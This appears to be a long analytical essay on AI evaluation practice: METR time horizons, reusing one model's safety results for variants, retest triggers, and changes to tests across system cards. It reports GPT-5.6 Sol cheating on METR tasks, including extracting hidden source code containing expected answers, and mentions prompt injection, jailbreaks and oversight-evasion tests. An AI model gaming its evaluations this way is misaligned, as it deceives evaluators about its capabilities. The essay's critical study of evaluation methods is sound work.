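A constant doubling time does not necessarily mean that ability grows at a constant rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour. Later doublings came faster, even though they should have been harder.

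The hours also apply to a particular kind of work. METR's testers have less background knowledge of a task than people who do similar work every day, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR used a very small and biased sample of testers, and that its tasks rarely penalize mistakes and never require working with other agents. METR acknowledges that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

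OpenAI's internal data suggest that the difference is large. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A METR-style curve fitted to the October figures crosses 50% at tasks of a little over two hours, far short of a work week.

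Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80% success at tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. He concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Part of the gap between his estimates and METR's arises because METR measures task length by how long skilled generalists take, and an expert may be up to ten times faster, but Naam finds that the gap is larger than this would explain. His evidence is a strong reason not to read METR's horizons as hours of a researcher's own work, but it doesn't show that METR's numbers are wrong for METR's tasks.

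METR also tested judgement in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in performance on tasks that software can score would not have predicted either result.

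### When the tasks run out

To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can move a strong model's estimated horizon by many hours. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, given the logistic curve, solving one more task is almost enough to keep a new model on the exponential trend. This is a fair concern about how much individual tasks affect the estimate, but it doesn't explain why new models keep solving more of them.

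The gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons also suggests that the 50% figure is unreliable. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. If the curve had kept the same slope, an 80% horizon of 70 minutes would have meant a 50% horizon of about 7 hours. The two horizons had previously risen together. One explanation for the change, raised in the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, is that measurement noise inflated the recent 50% estimates.

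In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart but could report only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. It noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In early September, the page still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR tests only some releases and publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. The chart may therefore omit models that are too capable to measure, in which case a trend fitted to the remaining ones would understate progress.

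### Judging GPT-5.6 Sol without a usable measurement

The problem became acute when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

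| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting Sol's cheating as failure underestimates its ability if it could have solved some of these tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for the wrong skill, and excluding the cheating attempts removes all data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

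METR still had to judge whether Sol could be dangerous. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, citing other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which is above High.

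This reasoning assumes that the other benchmarks would have shown a jump if there had been one. A saturated benchmark would not have shown it, and a benchmark of short problems might miss an improvement that was mainly on long projects. Cheating on those benchmarks is less of a concern here, because it would make Sol look more capable than it was.

The trend gives a reasonable expectation for a model before anyone tests it, but it is not evidence that the model follows the trend. The expectation is also imprecise: for a model released in July 2026, METR's slowest and fastest doubling times imply horizons of about 12 and 31 hours. Sol's result of 11.3 hours would be close to the slow trend, while 71 hours would be more than double the fast one. An evaluator who wants to know whether Sol has departed from the trend can't use the trend to choose between these results.

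The comparison with the state of the art is reassuring only if existing models are well below the threshold. METR had no reliable upper limit for Mythos Preview, so it also had to judge this from other evidence. METR's conclusion does leave a large margin for error, since a model could be well ahead of the trend and still be far from automating all AI research. Sol later failed on AISI's Zero Energy network, which also gave no sign of a hidden jump in capability.

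A similar extrapolation did miss a jump a few months later. *Think Fast* estimated time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Those tasks are also close to saturation, so the estimate is rough, but even its widest range, from 8 minutes to an hour, is entirely above the level forecast for 2028. Assuming continuity with earlier models would have greatly underestimated Astra.

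### Staff surveys as replacement evidence

Anthropic faced the same difficulty with Mythos Preview, and its replacement evidence included the survey in which one of 18 staff thought the model could already do an entry-level research job. Even if the 18 were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, the true share who agreed could have been as high as about 27%. Respondents outside the development team also had at most six weeks to find out what the model could do, because Anthropic first made it available internally on 24 February 2026 and published the system card on 7 April.

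The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised this kind of evidence after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. He agreed with Anthropic that the model was very likely below the relevant thresholds, but said he would have been much less sure if he had seen only the system card. His confidence depended heavily on assuming that Opus 4.5 was not a radical departure from earlier models or a big increase in scale. He also relied on METR's time horizons and on assumptions about how Anthropic had run its tests and survey.

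Greenblatt objected in particular to the survey's cut-off. Anthropic's criterion was met if most respondents thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Under that rule, the result would be the same even if a quarter of the staff believed the model could replace a junior researcher, which Greenblatt argued would be strong evidence that the model might be over the threshold. In the later Mythos Preview survey, just over a quarter of respondents thought the model either already qualified or had an even chance of qualifying after three more months of work.

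He recommended giving staff more than one or two weeks with a model before surveying them, publishing the exact questions and lowering the cut-off. He also wanted harder tests, such as research tasks that take a person a week or two. These would reduce the need to assume continuity. That assumption may have been weak even for Opus 4.5, which a commenter said had plausibly received far more reinforcement learning than earlier Opus models.

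In November 2026, METR published an outside check on Anthropic's staff estimates, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR estimated that capabilities were improving only about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff ratings as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and faster individual work does not speed up the whole company equally.

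A recent Anthropic system card had estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. In the assessment, METR included models that Anthropic had not released, and the estimate rose to 1.9. Outsiders who judge a developer's progress by its published models are therefore relying on older data.

Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached its threshold of two years of progress in one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra as writing, after METR's report, that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. METR's central estimates are that the pace of progress has doubled and that about 80% of the increase comes from AI. AI alone would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. Both figures are uncertain enough that the true value could be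 on either side, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

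## Applying one model's test results to another

Most large AI models have close variants, such as a smaller version, an update or a more expensive setting of the same model. Developers do not always repeat every test on each variant. They often use a *carried-over result*, which is a test result from one model used as evidence about another model or configuration. More frequent releases increase the pressure to do this, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* cites them as a reason for needing evaluations that scale.

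When a developer carries a reassuring result over, it makes an argument like this:

1. We tested model A and found it below a capability threshold.
2. Model B is no more capable than model A in the relevant way.
3. Model B is therefore below the threshold too.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The words "in the relevant way" matter because two models with the same general ability can differ a lot in one dangerous skill. The first premise can also be wrong. If weak elicitation lowered A's score, both models could be above the threshold.

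Carrying over a worrying result is much safer than carrying over a reassuring one. If a developer treats model A as dangerous and gives model B the same rating, the worst outcome is that B gets safeguards it didn't need. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry, and applies that rating to a more powerful setting of the model. The difficult cases are those where a developer carries over a finding that a model is below a risk threshold. The EU's code of practice also allows this for models that count as similarly safe.

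### Smaller and weaker models

The argument is strongest for a smaller version of the tested model from the same generation. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, OpenAI reports 46.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 40.3% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, the larger model got 55% right and the smaller one 22%. The gap varies widely between tests, but a developer who only wants to show that the smaller model is below a threshold doesn't need to know the size of the gap.

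The same comparison fails across generations. On HealthBench Hard, gpt-5-thinking-mini scored well above o3, OpenAI's previous large reasoning model, which scored 31.6%. A developer therefore can't use test results from an older large model to rule out a capability in a newer small one.

Applying one model's results to another also works only for abilities. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with 40% for the larger model, because it declined to answer far more often. This difference favoured the smaller model, but nobody could have predicted its behaviour from its size.

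OpenAI used a looser form of the argument for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025 without a system card. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" because reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's test results could not cover it. The results for o3 could cover it only if o3 was also more capable at dangerous tasks.

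It probably was, since most such tasks are hard problems where long reasoning helps, and OpenAI had rated o3 below its High level. Still, the claim of winning on "many benchmarks" did not specify which ones, and without a system card readers could not check the ones that mattered. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its *Model Release Notes* reported that the model had gone through standard safety evaluations and referred readers to a new website for the results.

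GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3, but that did not guarantee it would be as hard to misuse as earlier models. CyberScoop reports that the security vendor SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated tests and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. This is weak evidence because a security vendor has an interest in finding problems, but it addresses how easily the model can be misused, which a comparison of capabilities cannot show.

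### Updates and new generations

When developers update a model, they know what they changed and can often argue that the change was minor. OpenAI ran most of its evaluations of o3-mini, released in January 2025, on the final model. It reused earlier results for red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and for two persuasion studies with human participants. Those results came from a near-final checkpoint with the same base model and slightly less post-training. Red teaming and the persuasion studies would have taken the most human effort to repeat, which is probably why OpenAI reused their results.

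Small updates can have unintended effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini update within a week, after its monitoring tools detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI had meant the update to improve the length of the model's responses. Weeks earlier, it had reverted an update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable. GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a test of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, although OpenAI attributes some of the errors to the grader.

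All three cases are about behaviour, and a change to response length is unlikely to teach a model virology. But they do show that an update's purpose is a poor guide to everything it changes. (Carrying a result over also assumes that users get the version the developer tested. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI manager who says the company never silently changes models in its API, with one named exception.)

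#### An audit of four open model lines

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores change from one model generation to the next. It tested three successive generations of each of four openly downloadable model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each of the 12 models answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, social bias and safety, in three prompt formats, for a total of 180 evaluations and about 36,000 individual decisions.

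The researchers averaged each model's scores over the three prompts and compared them with the next generation's. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.00 percentage points, and 47.5% of the changes were declines. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen's score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

Scores based on 200 questions would vary somewhat even if the models were equally good. To estimate this noise, Fan and colleagues assumed that all three generations of a line had the same true success rate on each benchmark and prompt, and simulated their scores 5,000 times. The average change in the simulations was 2.22 points, and the average real change was about 3.6 times as large. The simulation treats all results as independent, but they were not, because every model answered the same questions. The researchers therefore present the ratio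 as a rough comparison, not a test of statistical significance.

No single benchmark or model line was responsible for the average change, which stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when each was left out in turn. Growth in model size did not explain it either, since scores still changed by 7.68 points in the five transitions where the number of parameters stayed the same.

The average change in the published scores differed considerably between model lines, though. It was 11.3 points for Qwen but only 3.7 for Mistral, not far above the simulated noise. Mistral's old scores would therefore have been fairly good estimates of the new ones, but a buyer could have learned that only by running the tests again.

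Some of the changes may come from the test setup. The researchers cut off every response after 64 tokens, even when the prompt asked the model to reason before answering. A newer model that reasons for longer could lose points this way without being less truthful or more biased.

The audit covers models with at most 12 billion parameters, and four of its five benchmarks are non-standard versions. It also compares whole generations, which differ more than a model and its latest update. Most importantly, it tests trustworthiness rather than dangerous abilities. Developers' training choices can raise or lower a trust score, whereas dangerous abilities tend to rise as models become more capable. An old result for a dangerous ability is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Fan and colleagues don't estimate by how much, but in Irregular's cyberattack scenarios GPT-6 Astra succeeded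 more than twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Fine-tuned versions

In May 2025 OpenAI switched Operator, a tool that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, to a fine-tuned version of o3, meaning one trained further for a particular purpose. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) stated that this version "inherits" o3's ratings, which were below High for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for self-improvement.

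It gave three reasons. The model had received minimal additional training, including examples of when to refuse a request or ask for confirmation. It had no direct access to a coding environment or terminal. The new version also did worse than o3 on OpenAI's biology tests.

These reasons support the biology rating better than the cybersecurity and self-improvement ratings, because OpenAI had a measured result for biology but relied on the minimal training and the missing terminal for the other two. The missing terminal limits what people can do with Operator but doesn't make the model less capable, so those two ratings would need a new justification if OpenAI later connected the model to other tools. OpenAI also acknowledges that Operator introduces new risks compared with o3 because it acts in the real world.

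The purpose of the fine-tuning matters. Training a model in when to refuse is unlikely to make it better at cyberattacks, but training it in cybersecurity is meant to improve the skills a cyber threshold covers. In April 2025, a Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, worried that Google might then stop publishing separate results for versions tailored to coding or cybersecurity. He pointed out that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model they are based on.

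### The same weights with more computing

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by using more computing power on each answer, without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). OpenAI offers this as a "pro" setting. For GPT-5, it described the method as parallel computing at the time of use, which generally means the model makes several attempts at once and the system combines them or picks the best.

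OpenAI called the safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro and did not rerun those evaluations in the pro setting. It did rerun its biology tests, because the pro setting can raise some scores and the model was already close to the High level.

#### The dispute over o3-pro

OpenAI had already been criticised for launching o3-pro in June 2025 without its own system card. It said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card for safety details. In the same announcement, it reported that o3-pro consistently outperformed o3 on academic tests and that expert reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3 in every category they tested.

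Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He could imagine reasons for skipping a full assessment, such as small expected differences and other launches that needed the time, but wrote that OpenAI "should just say that" if so. Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's results on the same charts as o3's, since the results had presumably changed. After the GPT-5 release, he argued in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that OpenAI should run its dangerous-capability tests only on the pro setting, except where time is limited.

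Brundage's request is reasonable. OpenAI could have met it in a sentence or two, and readers could then have distinguished a considered decision from an oversight. The reference to the o3 card shows which model OpenAI tested, but not whether anyone considered what the extra computing might change.

#### Later pro releases

The same thing happened with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only the standard version. The two researchers noticed the gap by accident when they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and found that Pro did considerably better.

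They later added a correction after learning that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that the pro versions were probably the same models with extra software around them. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's other safeguards still applied. But they found no public evidence that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.4 Pro for safety, so they could not tell whether the company had considered the biology exception it made for GPT-5.

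The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), was clearer. It states that the company "generally" treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This largely meets Brundage's demand, although readers still have to trust OpenAI's judgement about which tests to repeat.

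#### How much extra attempts can matter

A commenter on Mahajan's post suggested that OpenAI might defend the practice by arguing that tests of the underlying model should show it is safe even if someone builds malicious software around it, and that a pro setting is only more software. Customers can already partly imitate the setting by asking the standard model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer.

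This defence is sound if the original tests allowed for such use. If they gave the model only one attempt per task, the difference can be large. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If 16 attempts are independent and someone can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{16} \approx 0.56$$

A model that looked nearly harmless in the test would then succeed more than half the time. OpenAI has not disclosed how o3-pro works, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3-pro may be too smart for small talk* notes, so the 16 attempts are only an illustration. The result also depends heavily on the two assumptions:

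| What is true of the attempts | Chance of success with 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| Independent, and the system always recognises a correct answer | 56% |
| Independent, but it picks out a correct answer only half the time | 28% |
| Half the tasks are impossible, and the model succeeds in 10% of attempts at the rest | 41% |
| The model always solves the same 5% of tasks and never the others | 5% |

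An attacker can easily tell whether a cyberattack has succeeded, because they either get into the system or don't. Success is much harder to recognise with instructions for growing a virus, because finding out which of 16 answers is right may take weeks in a laboratory. All else being equal, extra attempts should therefore raise the risk more in cybersecurity than in biology. A developer can largely determine how much extra attempts help by giving the standard model many attempts in the original test and reporting how often at least one succeeds.

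### When to test again

Developers can limit the risk of relying on old results with a *retest trigger*, a rule that requires new tests after a certain amount of change or time. Anthropic used to have one based on *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as if they were additional computing power. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic would routinely check whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold since the last comprehensive assessment, and would carry out a new one if so. The post objects that "routinely" set no deadline for the check. Anthropic has since rebuilt its policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), around what it calls Risk Reports.

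Ho and colleagues' estimates, which are very uncertain, imply that the effective compute of the best models grew about 26-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take about five months, so the two limits were similarly strict.

Most importantly, the rule counted from the last assessment. Suppose each release uses three times the effective compute of the one before, and each tripling doubles the model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) at a dangerous task. The developer's threshold is a 20% success rate.

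| Release | Compute relative to previous release | Compute relative to last tested model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tested) | – | 1 | 2% |
| B | 3 times | 3 times | 4% |
| C | 3 times | 9 times | 8% |
| D | 3 times | 27 times | 14% |
| E | 3 times | 81 times | 25% |

A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor never finds a fourfold increase, so it releases model E without testing it, even though E is above the threshold. If the developer instead compares each model with the last one it tested, it has to test model C, which is still well below the threshold.

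Even a good trigger allows some growth between tests, so developers also need a *safety margin*, a gap between the tested model's result and the threshold. The margin also has to cover weak elicitation. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee conceded that the company's earlier tests had significantly under-elicited its models, but argued that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. That argument was reasonable at the time, but it gets weaker as models approach the thresholds. When GPT-5 was close to the High level in biology, OpenAI tested the pro setting directly instead of relying on a margin.

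The margin may have to be large. In the example above, a fourfold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds of success by about 2.4. For every untested successor to stay below a 20% success rate, the last tested model must succeed less than about 9% of the time. If users can also make 16 independent attempts and recognise a success, the limit falls to about 0.6% per attempt. To be 95% confident that the model is below that limit, the developer would need about 500 attempts without a success, whereas AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones.

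Fan and colleagues recommend a stricter trigger for trust scores, with a new audit after any change to a model's weights, size, instruction training, chat format or tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). This would catch nearly every update and fine-tuned version, but it would require far more testing. Neither this trigger nor one based on training compute would catch a pro setting, which leaves all of those features unchanged. To catch it, a developer would need a rule that also counts the computing a model can use on each answer.

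## How the set of reported tests changes between releases

Retest triggers determine when a developer tests again, but not which tests it runs. Developers often change their tests for good reasons, because old tests become too easy, new risks appear, or a grader turns out to be faulty. But each change makes it harder to tell whether a new model is safer or more dangerous than the last. How much harder depends on what changed and whether any model has results on both the old and new tests.

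### Retiring a saturated test

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or email, to turn the system against its user. OpenAI retired two tests of resistance to such attacks, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI's scores from a month earlier support this, with GPT-5.6 Sol resisting every attack in the connectors test and even the older GPT-5.3 Instant resisting 99.8%.

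Readers probably lost little information from this change. OpenAI had already said in its GPT-5.2 system card that its connector and function-calling tests shared some data with training, so a high score did not show that a model could resist new kinds of attack.

OpenAI now tests models with attacks generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker it introduced with GPT-5.6. Resistance to indirect attacks, which arrive through third-party content, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so these attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. Astra scored 99.99% on attacks by the user, so that part of the new test became saturated within about two months. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so these scores may again overstate resistance to unfamiliar attacks, which makes a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan useful.

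Developers can still use a saturated test to catch regressions, because a sudden drop from 100% would show that an update had broken something. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks by checking that new models resist the ones it found in earlier rounds of testing. A developer could keep running any retired test in the same way and report the result only when a model fails.

### Replacing a test with a harder one

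OpenAI's "Standard" tests measured how often models produced disallowed content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. When models came close to saturating them, OpenAI introduced its "Production Benchmarks", which resemble difficult conversations from real use. It built them around cases its existing models handled badly. Models still have room to improve on the new tests. In August 2026, Sol's scores ranged from 76.5% on gore to 99.7% on nonviolent illicit behaviour.

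Harder prompts are better for comparing models, but they don't measure how often people receive harmful answers in ordinary use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also used prompts that represented ordinary use, and estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs. The August 2026 system card has no such estimate, and OpenAI warns that error rates on the Production Benchmarks do not represent average traffic.

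Building a test from old failures also favours new models. Suppose two models are equally safe and each answers 100 out of 1,000 prompts badly, but they share only 50 of those failures. If the developer builds a test from the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 50%. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests. It expected earlier models to do worse because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat them. To check how well Astra's resistance generalises, OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. This addresses overfitting to the training attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

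### Changing a test without changing its name

OpenAI warns readers against comparing scores across system cards, and its August health results show why. Sol scored 31.4% on HealthBench Hard, far below the 46.2% that gpt-5-thinking scored a year earlier and about the same as o3, an even older model. A reader who compared the cards might conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse at health tasks over the year.

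OpenAI had since begun adjusting the scores for answer length, because longer answers can earn more points without being more useful. On HealthBench Hard, the adjustment adds 3.92 points for every 500 characters under 2,000 and subtracts the same amount for every 500 over. Sol's answers averaged 1,450 characters, so the adjustment added 4.3 points to its original score of 27.1% and cannot explain why it scored lower than gpt-5-thinking. Reasoning effort is the more likely cause, because OpenAI's August results compare Sol with the company's fast Instant models, while gpt-5-thinking reasoned before answering.

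The scoring rule can change too. OpenAI's standard content tests score only the last reply in a conversation. Its newer mental health tests use simulated users who react to what the model writes, and score every reply. If one of 20 replies is harmful but the last one is fine, the conversation passes under the old rule and scores 95% under the new one. Between August and September, OpenAI also renamed the main measure for its Production Benchmarks from "not unsafe" to "safe completion rate" and described it as covering the model's actions as well as its responses.

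A single system card can change after publication. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the tests. To reduce confusion, it had earlier removed a comparison plot from the section on models that reason about how they will be graded. OpenAI lists both changes in a log at the top of the card.

#### Testing safety and capability at different settings

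OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, because most people use the models that way. It ran the capability tests at maximum effort to measure the most the models could do. Both choices make sense for their purpose, but they leave safety at higher effort and capability at lower effort untested.

Paying users can move a slider to make Sol reason for longer, but the safety scores do not show how Sol responds to harmful requests at those settings. Longer reasoning might help Sol detect a user's hidden intention, or it might lead Sol to justify helping. The capability tests do not show what someone could achieve with quick, cheap answers, which matters for attacks that depend on volume, such as scanning thousands of websites for weaknesses.

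OpenAI reports Sol's safety results with the least reasoning and its capability results with the most, so readers can't tell how reliably Sol refuses dangerous requests when it is most capable. This is the most important gap, and OpenAI could fill it by repeating a sample of the safety tests at maximum effort.

### Removing a risk category

A developer that replaces a test is still trying to assess the same risk, but if it removes the whole risk category from its policy, it no longer has to assess that risk.

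OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked. In January 2025, OpenAI's evidence on o3-mini included two persuasion studies with human participants. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would instead manage the risk through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse of its products.

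This reasoning has some merit, because the harm from a propaganda campaign depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches, and a laboratory study cannot measure either. But usage rules and investigations do not measure a model's persuasiveness before release, and investigators can act only on misuse they detect. By August 2026, OpenAI's system card covered three risk categories and contained no persuasion test, so readers could not tell from it whether the new models were more persuasive than o3-mini.

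Google still tests a similar ability under the name "harmful manipulation". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model had some ability to influence people's beliefs and behaviour in one-on-one conversations, but remained below the level that triggers an alert. Readers can question that judgement because Google published it.

A topic can also disappear from a developer's reports without any change in policy. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks, prompt injection, images, hallucinations, health and deception. The August 2026 card covers all of these topics except deception. OpenAI gave no reason for the omission, and a reader would notice it only by comparing the contents lists. OpenAI may have relied on tests of the July version of GPT-5.6, as it said it did for self-improvement.

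### Changing the comparison model

A score is more useful when readers can compare it with another model's, but their conclusion can depend on which comparison they make. In the August system card, for example, OpenAI published results for several versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that Sol and Luna were replacing.

| Test (share of safe responses) | GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
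|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Sol did better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant on all three tests and worse than the June update on all three. OpenAI used the June update for its written comparison and acknowledged the declines. This was the right choice, since it was the version people were using until then. (OpenAI adds that it saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried Sol with real users, and that it will investigate the difference.)

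Google compared most of Gemini 3.7 Flash's safety results with those of Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it compared the model's ability to evade oversight with that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A footnote on the tone of refusals names Gemini 3 Flash as the comparison model, although the table's heading names Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Google also published only the differences between models' safety scores, not the scores themselves. On the text safety test, violations rose by 1.17 percentage points compared with 3.6 Flash, which would more than double a rate of 1% but be a minor change to a rate of 30%. Google considers the two models similar and says its reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Readers also cannot add up the differences across releases, because Google says it improved the tests and the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards.

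Mowshowitz makes a more serious accusation about Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026. He writes that Google's safety report compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always has the better result. He considers sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, the clearest of several examples.

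Google could have switched between the two models in good faith. Gemini 3.1 Pro was its previous large model and 3.8 Flash was its most recent model, so both are natural comparisons, and Google may not have run every test on both. It would be misleading if Google had both scores and published only the one that made Argon look better. Readers could tell whether this happened if Google published both models' scores on every test, or marked any score it did not have.

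### Publishing the report after the release

When a report comes late, people use a model before they can find out how the developer tested it. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Google's spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to Fortune, the spokesperson had first given this answer on 2 April. Google published a model card later that month.

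If Google's account is correct, it had tested the model on time, and only the public evidence was missing. But outsiders could not tell this apart from a release where important tests had not been run, and they could not point out a gap in the tests before people began using the model.

Google published part of the evidence for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. The model card refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for the training data, the safety policies and the approach to testing content safety. It includes separate results for 3.7 Flash on severe risks, but as written judgements with almost no scores. Google promised a fuller report with details "shortly", but gave no date.

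Readers need the scores to check Google's judgements, some of which were close. In the tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, some experts obtained accurate, actionable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert level but not the critical one, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details. The longer readers wait for the report, the less it can influence anyone's decision to use the model. Google's Flash line was already at version 3.8 by the time Google reported on Argon.

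OpenAI also released its evidence on GPT-5.6 in stages, but it tied each stage to a step in the release. It published a system card with the preview in June 2026 and said it planned to publish an updated version when it made the models generally available.

### Where coverage has widened

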